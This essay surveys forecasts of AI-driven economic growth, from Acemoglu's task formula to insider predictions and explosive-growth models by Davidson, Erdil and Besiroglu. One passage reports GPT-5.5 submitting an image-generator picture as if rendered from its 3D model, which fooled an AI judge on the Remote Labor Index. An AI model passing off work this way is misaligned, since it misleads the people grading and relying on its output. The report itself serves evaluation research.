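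The evidence on easy and hard tasks is mixed. Research problems in mathematics are extremely hard for people, but a computer can often check the proof, which gives an AI system a clear measure of success. Fast progress in mathematics therefore fits Acemoglu's theory fairly well. The GDPval results fit it less well, because models improved quickly even though many of the tasks have no single right answer.

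The Remote Labor Index gives the theory some support. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human judges and calibrated it on older models, where it agreed with them. But the AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was crude. To notice this, the judge would have had to open the file in design software, which current systems do poorly. If AI can't reliably tell good work from bad, it is harder to train AI on that work, much as Acemoglu argued.

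Comparisons with past technologies have held up so far, because they are mostly about how an economy responds. Frey cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder, which shows labour productivity growing by only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025, against a headline rate of 1.8%. Carollo and colleagues also think the recent pickup in American productivity has causes that predate generative AI. Someone could therefore have forecast AI capability badly and still been roughly right about productivity up to 2026.

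### Putting better AI into the formula

Suppose Acemoglu was far too cautious about AI. Let half of all tasks be exposed, let AI pay for itself in 80% of those, and let it cut labour costs in half. With his labour share unchanged, the gain is

0.50 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.535 ≈ 0.107

or nearly 11% over ten years. That is about 16 times his estimate. The table compares it with the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, using the MIT Stone Center's conversion of their inputs.

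| | Acemoglu | Generous inputs | Korinek and colleagues, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed or affected | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Share where firms use AI | 23% | 80% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 50% | 55% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 53.5% | 60% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 10.7% in 10 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
| TFP gain per year, in points | 0.07 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

An extra percentage point of TFP growth a year would be historic. With Acemoglu's multiplier of 1.75 for added equipment, it would raise American GDP growth from 2% to almost 4%, close to the 4 to 5% that Moll and Imas consider reasonable. But that is far short of explosive growth, which this formula can't produce even if AI does every task for free. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches 15% a year, but it uses a fuller model that includes innovation, and growth speeds up towards the end.

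Hulten's theorem assumes small changes. A 50% saving in labour costs across 40% of the economy is larger than that, but the error from applying the theorem is still modest. If people keep buying everything in the same proportions, a 10.7% fall in costs lets the same spending buy 12% more. If tasks can easily replace one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, spending moves towards whatever AI has made cheaper and the gain is about 15%.

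The formula stops being useful when AI is much more capable. Suppose AI cut the entire cost of 90% of activities, equipment included, by 95%. Multiplying shares by savings gives a productivity gain of 86%, but the economy would become about 7 times as productive with fixed proportions and about 18 times with an elasticity of substitution of 2. The result then depends heavily on how easily cheap tasks can replace expensive ones, an economic question that Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have studied.

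Anthropic tried a version of the calculation in November 2025, using data from conversations with its Claude models. Adhikari (2026) compares the result with Acemoglu's. In both estimates, AI affects tasks that account for 18 to 20% of wages. People with AI worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast in the experiments, whereas the Claude data suggest 9 to 12 times. Anthropic's data imply that AI would add 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, compared with 0.06 in Acemoglu's estimate.

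Adhikari attributes the gap to the difference in speed, but in Acemoglu's version of the formula, speed explains only part of it. Someone who works ten times as fast saves 90% of the time, which is only 3.3 times Acemoglu's 27%. Changing only that input gives 0.22 points a year. To get close to 1 point, a forecaster also has to drop the assumption that AI pays for itself in only 23% of exposed tasks.

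It could arguably be dropped, since people evidently think Claude is worth using for these tasks. But they probably choose tasks Claude does well, and a conversation doesn't show how long they spend checking the answer. Even if the Claude data are accurate, they lead to about the same result as the generous inputs above.

### Does economic training hide the problem?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re: future AI* that economics textbooks teach ideas that work for most purposes but mislead people about AGI. In his view, economists therefore go wrong before they choose any inputs. One example is the division between labour and capital. Economists learn one set of intuitions about workers and another about machines, but AGI would fit neither, because firms could manufacture it like a machine and it could learn new jobs like a person.

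In the discussion below the post, Byrnes illustrates this with population growth. When a population grows, demand rises for nearly everything, production rises too, and many products become cheaper as producers gain experience and scale. Byrnes then asks the reader to replace "humans" with "AGIs". He says economists tend to object that labour automation has never looked like this, so there must be a mistake. He replies that AGI "is not labor automation, it's something entirely new".

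One commenter objected that people consume for their own enjoyment and AIs don't, so it is unclear what the extra production would be for. Byrnes replied that an economy can run on ambitious projects as well as on films and cars, and that AIs working on a cure for cancer would need supplies just as Jeff Bezos's rocket company does. The commenter answered that Bezos can spend his own money without expecting a return, but if every large listed company did the same, investors would revalue them and cause a collapse. That may be a problem for financing such an economy, but it doesn't show that the AIs couldn't produce the goods.

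Byrnes's evidence that economics training is to blame is weaker. It comes from reading economists and talking to them, including tenured professors and specialists in automation. Several economists in the discussion agreed with him, and one wrote that colleagues silently assume AI will always be a tool that people use. Another commenter pointed out that most academics in every field doubt superintelligence will arrive within a decade or so, which makes economics courses an unlikely cause. Byrnes accepts that other fields make similar mistakes, but he doesn't think the real disagreement is about when superintelligence will arrive. He argues that people already plan for the climate of 2100, so anyone who truly expected superintelligence within 50 years would treat it as central to their view of the future.

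The best reply comes from economists who have put AGI into their models. Korinek and Suh use a standard task model with labour and capital, and in one of their scenarios growth is 18% and wages fall by about 85%. So economists can reach radical conclusions using the textbook categories. Moll and Imas may be wrong to expect only moderate growth, but not because they overlooked what AI can do.

Byrnes's criticism still applies to economists who never consider AGI, and perhaps to a lesser extent to Moll and Imas, who limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years and decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. Economists seem to be ignoring AGI less than they used to. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes Ben Casselman of the New York Times, who wrote that economists had often discussed AI with scepticism "bordering on dismissiveness". Casselman found that most still saw little sign of disruption in the job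 market but had begun to take the possibility seriously.

### Acemoglu's position in 2026

Acemoglu's forecast has hardly changed. In December 2024, MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024) quoted him as saying that in 2030 most companies would be "doing more or less the same things". In April 2026, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported his view that widespread automation would not arrive in the next few years. Two months later, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported his estimate that AI would add about 0.55% to TFP over a decade, with about 5% of tasks automated profitably.

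According to Digital Today, he regards AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, as tools for particular tasks and doubts that they can take over whole jobs, because a job combines many tasks. An X-ray technician, for example, has 30. This is a good argument about employment, but it gives little support to his productivity forecast, because his formula counts tasks. If an agent did ten of the technician's 30 tasks more cheaply, the saving would count whether or not the technician kept the job.

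His other reasons bear more directly on productivity. He repeated his point about easy tasks to Lichtenberg, and added that current models can't read a room or connect distant ideas. He said that for really large gains from automation, "we really, really need something close to AGI". So his low number depends on a prediction about AI, that it won't get close to AGI within the decade. His support for that prediction is mostly a list of things today's models do badly. Fable 5 failed on 84% of freelance projects, which suggests that the list is fair for now, but the best score rose sixfold in eight months.

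By October 2026, Acemoglu's emphasis had shifted from what AI can do to whether it is reliable. In a debate that Gans (2026) collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he wrote that current models undoubtedly have "impressive capabilities". But he suspects that AI companies are building "distorted intelligence", systems that pursue badly specified goals and malfunction more often as people demand more of them. He would confine AI to safe uses.

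Gans replied that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, which is the traditional worry in AI safety, and that confining AI would stop people from discovering what it is good for. If Acemoglu is right, even very capable AI could add little to growth for a while, because firms would have to check its work or keep it out of important tasks. In his formula, that would lower the share of tasks in which AI pays for itself, even if it scored well on tests.

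## How AI researchers argue for very fast growth

People who build AI systems have mostly published their growth numbers in essays, interviews and social media posts, where readers don't expect a full economic model. Some give reasons an economist would recognise, while others make a judgment about AI and attach a growth rate to it.

### Amodei's numbers

Dario Amodei's longest discussion of growth is in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could achieve in five to ten years.

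He gives a growth rate of 20% a year, but only for developing countries, and calls it a "dream scenario". Half of that would come from AI advisers to finance ministries, which might repeat elsewhere the growth of about 10% a year that several East Asian economies had in the late 20th century. He credits that growth to planners who made a few important decisions well. The spread of new technology from AI-driven research would add another 10%.

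The East Asian precedent is real, but adding the two 10% parts together is doubtful. East Asian growth depended heavily on adopting technology that richer countries already had, so the first 10% already includes some of the second. Amodei also writes that 20% annual growth would take sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's current level within five to ten years. China's level is about $13,000, and growing 6.5-fold at that rate takes a little over ten years, or longer if the population is also growing.

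He has worked in biology and neuroscience but describes himself as an "informed amateur" in development economics. He is also less confident about growth than about inventions, because an economy involves "a lot of constraints from humans". Given these caveats, Ballantyne would probably not call this trespassing.

Amodei was less guarded in 2026. His January essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", treated growth of 10 to 20% a year as plausible once AI speeds up science, according to Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*. A month later he told the New York Times that AI could bring growth of 10 to 15%, which Moll and Imas discuss as a forecast for advanced economies. The East Asian precedent can't support such a forecast, because the United States has no richer country to catch up with.

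Amodei's January essay relies more on a capability curve and a headcount. Lockwood, in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, quotes its claim of "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". skybrian, in *Dario Amodei — The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes the headcount, a country of 50 million people who are all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Amodei's evidence for the curve includes METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability, though this is evidence about software tasks. Deriving a growth rate from either the curve or the headcount requires further assumptions about the economy.

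Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, told the annual IMF and World Bank meetings in October 2026 that American output could rise from about $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Co-Founder Claims AI Could Add Trillions To U.S. GDP* (2026). That is growth of about 10% a year for four years. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026) traced the forecast to one of Anthropic's internal economic models. Moll and Imas point out that in the model Anthropic has published, only the extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth.

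### Aschenbrenner, Douglas and "AI 2027"

Leopold Aschenbrenner studied economics and mathematics at Columbia University and wrote a paper on growth theory before he joined OpenAI. In his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", he writes that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond", a line Moll and Imas quote. He bases this on economists' growth models, which can produce such rates if machines replace all human labour, though he doesn't work through one. He also estimates that AI could supply the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, who would first improve AI itself and then robots and factories. He notes that some things could hold GDP back, such as laws that require human doctors and lawyers, or parents who still want a human nanny.

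Aschenbrenner compares the change to the Industrial Revolution. Besiroglu made this comparison most fully in his debate with Clancy. He argued that growth probably sped up when people took up farming and certainly did when they industrialised, so acceleration is "something of a historical norm".

The growth forecast this supports depends on whether one extrapolates the ratio of growth rates before and after the Industrial Revolution or the difference between them. Suppose growth was 0.1% a year before and 3% after. That is a 30-fold increase, and repeating it would bring growth to 90%. If the earlier rate was 0.3%, the increase was tenfold, and repeating it would give 30%. But in both cases growth rose by just under three percentage points, and repeating that would give about 6%. Since nobody knows the pre-industrial rate very precisely, the ratio is an unreliable basis for a forecast. The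 difference is less sensitive to that rate, but it gives a forecast close to what Moll and Imas expect.

In 2022, Mohammad Bavarian, a researcher at OpenAI, predicted that American growth would rise to "20+%" in ten years. He cited the pace of AI development and the prospect of demos becoming finished products. *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, replied that electricity, consumer goods and fast transport remade daily life in the fifty years after 1870, yet the blogger knew of no extreme growth statistics from that period. If growth was not extreme then, even a complete change in how people live can happen at ordinary growth rates.

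Sholto Douglas, who leads technical work on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, gave no reasons in the sentence that made his advice to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s famous, but he has explained his view elsewhere. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *Anthropic研究员：2030年代，普通人或比今天的富豪过得更好*, summarises his view that AI could compress centuries of technological progress into a few decades, with the cost of housing and goods falling towards the cost of the energy needed to make them. He thinks that if investment in AI computing keeps growing fast, AI could provide productive capacity equal to a second world GDP by the early 2030s. His forecast therefore extrapolates the growth in investment and then estimates how much the resulting computing capacity would be worth, and the second step is harder.

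"AI 2027", a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes GDP growth as "stratospheric" after superintelligent AI takes over much of the economy. Its main argument about speed is that an economy run by robots might double in under a year, as long as it has enough raw materials. They infer this from the fact that the modern economy doubles in about 20 years and China's doubled in about seven during its boom. They add that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and that some plants and insects double in weeks.

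The car factory is a weak comparison. It assembles parts from hundreds of suppliers, and the cars it produces can't build another car factory. The relevant figure is how long the whole supply chain, including mines, steelworks and chip plants, would take to reproduce itself, and we can't work that out from the weight of the cars.

### From millions of AI researchers to a growing economy

Besiroglu, who now runs Mechanize, gave a short version of the headcount argument at Stanford in October 2025, as reported in almamater.at's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*. A chip that costs about $50,000 performs roughly as many calculations per second as a human brain. If software used the chip as efficiently as the brain uses its neurons, the chip could do a person's work and earn back its price in about a year. Reinvesting the earnings in more chips would double the number of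 AI workers every year.

This requires software that nobody has written yet. It also requires chip factories to double their output each year without raising prices, electricity to cost very little, and the hundred-millionth AI worker to earn as much as the first.

Erdil and Besiroglu's formal version requires, among other conditions, that an AI system do one person's work for less than $15,000 a year and that the economy invest at least 20% of its output, according to the newsletter Faster, Please. A fifth of American output is about $6 trillion, which at that price would pay for 400 million AI workers for a year, more than twice the number of Americans with jobs. But the United States already invests about a fifth of its output in things like houses, roads and factories. To pay for the AI workers, Americans would have to build much less of everything else or consume much less. The $15,000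 condition, however, gets easier to meet as chips and software improve.

The argument that AIs doing research will make the economy grow fast usually leaves more unstated. Suppose Amodei's 50 million geniuses spend a year designing a battery that costs a tenth as much as today's.

Before anyone can sell a new car battery, technicians have to charge and discharge test cells thousands of times, regulators have to approve it, and carmakers have to redesign their cars around it. The need for this complementary work is the premise that AI researchers state most often. Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems that are inherently unpredictable, human institutions and the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around many of these over time, and thinks the main question is how fast.

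A battery design adds very little to GDP until somebody builds the factories to produce it. Physical capital takes time to install, and the money for it has to come from savings.

Demand also limits how much one invention can raise output. If batteries account for half a percent of all spending and an invention cuts their price by 90%, people will buy more batteries, but they will spend less on them in total unless they buy at least ten times as many. They will spend the savings on other things, such as rent and restaurant meals, which the invention has hardly made any cheaper. By Hulten's theorem, the invention raises productivity once, by 0.45%. Raising output by 30% in a single year would take nearly 60 inventions of that size, all fully adopted within the year.

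Prices matter for the researchers as well as for the batteries. At a salary of $100,000 each, 50 million researchers would be worth $5 trillion a year, a sixth of American GDP. But nobody would pay $100,000 for work that a company can copy for, say, $1,000. Statisticians value a firm's in-house research at its cost, so at $1,000 each the country of geniuses would directly add $50 billion to GDP. Its discoveries could be worth far more, but they would add to GDP only as other firms used them. Douglas's second world GDP has the same problem if it values AI's work at today's prices.

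Finally, GDP leaves out much of what the researchers might achieve. A single vaccine dose that replaces years of treatment makes people much better off, but it can reduce measured spending on health care. Moll and Imas also warn that GDP may miss some of the welfare gains from AI. Amodei could therefore be right that AI will defeat most diseases and still be wrong about growth of 10 to 15%.

The faster growth could also be temporary. If AI caused a one-time tenfold increase in research effort, the American estimate given earlier implies that technology would end up about twice as advanced as it would otherwise. Growth would then return to its old rate. It would stay high only if the number of AI researchers kept rising quickly, or if each discovery became easier.

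Each of these premises could be true. If AI could also run the tests, build the factories and make the chips, most of them would become more plausible at once. But that would mean automating nearly the whole economy, which requires much more of AI than doing research does.

### Why insiders might expect too much

Moll and Imas offer three explanations for what they consider unrealistic expectations. The main one is that people may extrapolate from their immediate environment to the rest of the economy. A programmer at an AI company has seen programming change completely within a few years, and so have most of the programmer's friends. But most of GDP consists of things like housing, health care, shops and government, which the programmer sees mainly as a customer.

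This is plausible, but it can't explain everything, since Karpathy made a much lower forecast in similar surroundings. The causation may also run the other way, because people who already expected AI to transform the economy had more reason to take a job building it.

The second explanation is motivated reasoning. People who work at AI companies often own part of them, and a forecast of enormous growth helps to justify large investments. Such forecasts also attract publicity. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, invites readers to choose their own growth rate and suggests a big one if they want press coverage.

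Amodei acknowledged this problem in 2024, when he wrote that AI companies praising the benefits of AI "can come off like propagandists" and gave this as a reason he had said little about those benefits. His growth forecasts also come with warnings about lost jobs and concentrated power, which an advertisement would be unlikely to include. Some people who expect very fast growth have bet their own money on it, including against Moll. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but describes both parties as sincere. Such bets are good evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, because people who reason this way usually believe their conclusions.

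The third explanation is that people have been seduced by the elegant mathematics of growth theory. Moll and Imas show how easily this could happen by putting "seemingly innocuous parameter values" into a textbook growth model of the kind they teach undergraduates and getting explosive growth. This explanation might apply to Aschenbrenner, or to Erdil and Besiroglu, but not to Bavarian or Douglas, whose published arguments contain no growth theory. Which of Moll and Imas's explanations fits a given person has to be decided case by case.

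### The same suspicions about economists

In his Stanford talk, Besiroglu suggested that economists anchor on the steady growth since the Second World War, prefer simple models based on observable data, and tend to study existing technologies becoming cheaper instead of entirely new capabilities. He cited a survey in which leading growth economists expected about 2% a year over the coming century, most of them with a 90% range of 1 to 4%, as almamater.at reports. That range is very narrow for a hundred years, and an economist with the same confidence in 1750 would have ruled out the Industrial Revolution.

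Economists also have a reputational motive to predict 2% growth rather than 30%, since predicting 30% could immediately make them look foolish. In an Epoch AI podcast about AI in 2040, featuring Epoch's director Jaime Sevilla and head of data Yafah Edelman, one speaker expected economists to respond to a forecast of 10% growth with "These people are insane".

Mathematics can make either side's argument appealing. Acemoglu's product of four numbers is at least as elegant as an explosive growth model. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey makes a related complaint about Jones and Tonetti's model of how bottlenecks limit growth. Coey thinks the model measures the effect of past automation well, but sees nothing particularly "AI" about it, because a growth economist would have recognised its basic parts ten years ago. Someone who thinks AI differs in kind from earlier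 automation therefore has little reason to be persuaded by it.

In Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the sceptic from the debate with Besiroglu concludes that neither side has strong arguments. Growth models can produce explosive growth or business as usual, depending on the assumptions, and months of structured discussion between the two camps have not made their forecasts converge. He thinks people's views come mostly from "a lifetime of evidence" that has almost nothing to do with AI. This seems to explain why the debate is stuck. But some of the starting beliefs can be checked, such as how fast AI improves or how much firms pay for it, and both camps could learn from the results.

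Knowing why someone believes a claim doesn't show that it is false, and a claim made without a model can be right. Technologists predicted an explosion in AI capabilities, and Moll and Imas, who doubt the growth forecasts, agree that it is already happening. That prediction didn't require a model of the economy, and people who work with AI every day had relevant evidence for it. They have much less evidence for a GDP forecast, so the missing steps matter more there.

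## Models in which AI does produce explosive growth

The AI researchers who forecast very fast growth mostly left out the steps between capable AI and a growing economy, but others have written those steps as equations. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) opened their slides for *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* with a passage from "Situational Awareness" in which Aschenbrenner argues that once AI can automate AI research, "that's enough" to start very fast progress. They then used growth theory to examine his claim. Most of the economics they needed is standard, and it leads to explosive growth under certain conditions.

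### Why growth is steady now

Output depends on technology, capital and labour. If a country doubled both its workforce and its capital, it could run a second copy of every factory and office, and output would double. If it doubled only its capital, output would rise by just 26%, assuming the usual one-third share for capital, because the same people would have to run twice as many machines.

Technology is different because two factories can use the same solar panel design as easily as one. So if a country doubles its workers and machines and also improves its designs, its output more than doubles.

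Growth theorists call an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because richer countries invest more, but labour in rich countries is not, since people there don't have more children when they get richer. A shortage of workers therefore limits how much investment can raise output, and long-run growth depends on how fast the workforce and technology grow.

Technology depends on people too. The idea production function given earlier, (1/A)·dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ)·I^λ, implies that research effort has to keep rising. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. So far it has done this by training and hiring more researchers, but the number of people is limited.

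### The condition for accelerating growth

Now suppose that AI can do any job, and that a firm can buy another AI worker the way it buys a machine. Labour becomes accumulable. Erdil and Besiroglu write output in this economy as Y = A·K^β, where K includes AI workers as well as ordinary capital. AI also does the research. Growth then speeds up without limit if

β + λ/φ > 1

Here a 1% rise in K raises output by β%, and a 1% rise in research effort eventually raises technology by (λ/φ)%.

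A 10% rise in output illustrates the condition. If people keep investing the same share of their income, the economy ends up with 10% more machines and AI workers, and 10% more research. By the copying argument, β is 1, so the extra machines and workers raise output by 10%. With λ/φ at 0.32, the extra research adds another 3.2%. The first 10% rise therefore leads to a further rise of 13.2%, which leads to an even larger one.

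If AI does all the research but people still do all the other work, K is ordinary capital and β is about a third. The same 10% then leads to only 6.5%, with 3.3% from capital and 3.2% from research, and each further round is smaller. AI would make the country richer, but the acceleration would fade. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the literature on automating nearly all work, similarly concluded that automating all production would dramatically raise the growth rate in a wide range of models, while automating research alone might not. This weakens arguments that derive explosive growth only from a large number of AI researchers.

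Growth that accelerates without limit can still take a long time to become explosive. With β at 1, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by only about a fifth. An economy growing at 3% would need roughly a century to reach 30%. Growth can become explosive within a decade or two only if it also jumps when AI workers arrive, and whether it does depends on what they cost.

### Davidson's study of 2021

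Tom Davidson made the case for accumulable labour at length in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated an 80% chance that AI would raise world growth to 20 or 30% a year by 2100. Davidson asked whether economics gave a good reason to dismiss that estimate, and concluded that it didn't.

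Part of Davidson's argument is historical. World economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. He explains this acceleration with a loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke in about 1880, when birth rates in rich countries began to fall even though incomes were rising. AI workers would restore it, because an economy with higher output could build more of them.

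His best evidence for the old loop is a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer. Rising seas separated five regions about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia with Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their ranking by level of technology exactly matched their ranking by original population. The odds of that happening by chance are 1 in 120. But Eurasia also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, which may explain its lead even if population had no effect.

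The long-run growth data are weaker evidence. Figures from before 1500 are too uncertain to rule out that growth jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution, instead of speeding up for millennia. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to the data that put the median date for explosive growth at 2043, but it also put growth in 2020 at 7%, about twice the normal rate at the time. When Davidson tied the curve to recent growth, the median moved to 2082.

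His second argument uses models that economists had built to explain growth since 1900. He changed one assumption, letting capital replace labour much more easily, and most of the models then produced explosive growth. His third argument is that someone who doesn't know why growth sped up in the past can't confidently rule out that it will speed up again.

Davidson considered many objections to explosive growth and found some partly convincing. The economist William Nordhaus had run seven tests for early signs of it in American data up to 2014. Five were negative, and the other two implied a date of about 2100. Davidson therefore became more doubtful about explosive growth before 2040, but not about the second half of the century. He was less convinced by the objection that output in some models becomes infinite at a fixed date. Physical limits would stop growth long before then, but a model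 can be accurate up to the point where it breaks down, as Newton's mechanics is at ordinary speeds.

In his conclusion he put the chance of explosive growth this century above 10%. He got this by multiplying a chance above 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time by a chance above one third that it would then cause explosive growth. Elsewhere in the report he gives his overall estimate as about 30%. Without such AI, he expected growth to slow, because population growth is slowing and there will be fewer new researchers.

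### What the economists who checked it said

Davidson's forecast came from outside academic economics and needed checking, so he arranged for economists to review it. Charles Jones and Dietrich Vollrath, both growth economists, commented on drafts, and Korinek reviewed them in depth. Benjamin Jones, who had written a well-known paper on AI and growth with Charles Jones and Philippe Aghion, wrote a review that he and Davidson then discussed at length.

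Benjamin Jones called the report balanced and particularly valued its account of feedback loops and accumulable inputs. He also agreed that growth had sped up enormously, since people in earlier centuries would have been too poor to survive if incomes had always grown at the modern rate. But he thought 30% growth by 2100 was very unlikely, though he declined to give a number.

One reason was the size of the change. After 25 years of 30% growth, people would be roughly a thousand times richer (more exactly, about 700 times). American income per person is now about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starvation, so by Jones's reckoning those 25 years would have to bring ten times the gains of all human history. Firms would have to replace new airports, aircraft and pilots' skills with something far better almost immediately, and the people who owned the old equipment or had the old skills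 would try to prevent it.

Davidson replied that for most of history, better technology had fed more people instead of making each person richer, so comparing incomes understates past progress. He preferred to say that ten years of 30% growth would bring as much progress as the past hundred years. Jones accepted that his comparison might be overstated, but said that much depended on how long the growth lasted. A century of it would make people 250 billion times richer, whereas a decade seemed "more plausible" to him. This concession matters because the report counts even a single year above 30% as explosive growth.

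Jones also objected to extrapolating the ratio of past growth rates, for the reason given earlier. Davidson partly agreed, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that 3% growth was impossible.

Jones also challenges the copying argument. Even when a task is automated, adding machines doesn't always produce more of what people want from it. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but putting twice as many on the road wouldn't get anyone across town faster, and might cause traffic jams. Someone would have to invent a faster way to travel. Copying the whole economy would still double the number of journeys, but if the number of people stays the same, they may not want twice as many journeys.

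Davidson suggested a way for incomes to rise without new inventions. If everyone in the world consumed as much as someone who spends $1 million a year, average income would rise a hundredfold, and doing that in 18 years would take annual growth of about 30%. Jones answered that poor countries already fail to use existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and that Davidson had not explained how AI would solve those problems. This seems right about poor countries, but Davidson's suggestion would also apply within rich ones, where most people consume far less than $1 million a year.

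They also disagreed about the arithmetic. Jones had calculated that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income by only 50%, because the other half would limit the gain. Davidson used what he understood to be a standard value for how easily one task can replace another, and got a fourfold rise. The published discussion does not settle which figure is right.

The economists who wrote reviews could do little to check the other part of Davidson's estimate, the probability that the AI would exist. He based that part on a survey of AI practitioners and on reports by himself and his colleagues. The practitioners put the chance of full automation by 2080 at about 30% or 60%, depending on how the survey worded the question.

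### Erdil and Besiroglu's review of 2023

Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu extended Davidson's work by calculating when growth would pass 30%. In the model mentioned earlier, where TFP stays flat, growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. The $15,000 cost mentioned earlier comes from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, combined with chip prices in 2023. At that cost, investing a fifth of output is enough.

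The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. At 10^16 calculations a second, which is also within the plausible range, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth would then be unlikely at 2023 prices. They expected chip prices to halve every two and a half years, which would make up the difference in a little over eight years. The calculation also assumes that chips hardly wear out. If 30% of them wore out each year, the economy would have to invest 40% of its output, a share some East Asian countries have reached.

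They also argue that AI could cause a temporary burst of growth. If AI took over 90% of tasks, output could rise about 30-fold, even if the remaining tasks severely limited it. Spread over ten years, that is growth of about 40% a year. They advise against relying on this argument if their others fail, partly because it assumes the supply of AI labour is practically unlimited.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation, scarce land and energy, the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want, and a preference for goods made by people. They judge most of these unlikely to prevent explosive growth. On regulation, they point out that England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers for decades, but smugglers took the technology abroad anyway. That example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from other countries, but it is weak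 evidence about whether a country will restrict a technology at home, as many did with nuclear power. Erdil and Besiroglu think the rewards from AI would be too large for such restrictions to last everywhere.

They put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly even, somewhat higher than Davidson did. They also wrote that they had searched harder for objections than for supporting arguments, yet became more convinced that explosive growth was plausible.

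### Does the result depend on a knife-edge?

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond called both forecasts "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics". In the simplest model of this kind, growth is constant if β is exactly 1 and fades if β is slightly lower, but if β is slightly higher, output accelerates toward infinity. Hammond didn't think anyone should forecast the world economy from a model so sensitive to one number.

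Explosive growth occurs over a range of parameter values, although the outcome changes completely at the boundary. Once AI does all the work and the research, the sum is 1.32, and Erdil and Besiroglu's condition holds for any β above 0.68. Constant growth requires an exact value, because each 10% rise in output has to lead to exactly another 10%. Davidson made this point in 2021, citing a proof by the economist Jakub Growiec that it applies to a wide class of models. He found one exception, a model by Pietro Peretto in which growth stays constant without an exact value because new firms keep dividing up the research. But the number of firms in that model grows faster than the population, which doesn't fit the concentration seen in many industries.

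Hammond's doubts about the 0.32 are harder to answer. Bloom and colleagues measured it on research done by people, and Hammond expects it to fall towards zero if an economy keeps adding AI researchers without a major breakthrough. If it reached zero, the sum would be exactly 1 with perfect copying and less than 1 if land, energy or anything else stayed scarce. Growth could still be fast for a time, because cheap AI workers can multiply quickly without better technology, but it would not keep accelerating. Hammond likewise thinks AI could speed up growth dramatically for a while, but he struggles to imagine a sustained 30%.

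### When partial automation is enough

The models of 2021 and 2023 treat technology as a single thing, and their main results require AI that can replace nearly all labour. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) relaxed both assumptions. One of its four authors is Korinek, who had reviewed Davidson's first report.

In their model, software, computer chips and general technology each have their own research sector, and progress in one can help the others. Google DeepMind's AlphaChip, for example, has helped design each generation of Google's AI chips since 2020, and those chips then run better AI. In a second feedback loop, AI makes the economy larger, which provides more money to invest in AI. The cost of building a leading AI model has risen about tenfold every two years, and if that continued, a single model in 2028 would cost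 more than 1% of American GDP. Investment can't keep growing at that rate unless AI also makes the economy larger.

Automation strengthens both loops because it replaces researchers, whose number doesn't rise with GDP, with chips, whose number does. An early draft, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, gives a simple condition. With the draft's estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, and labour receiving 60% of income, growth accelerates without limit if

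production + software research/1 + chip research/0.2 + general research/(0.6 × 3.1) > 1

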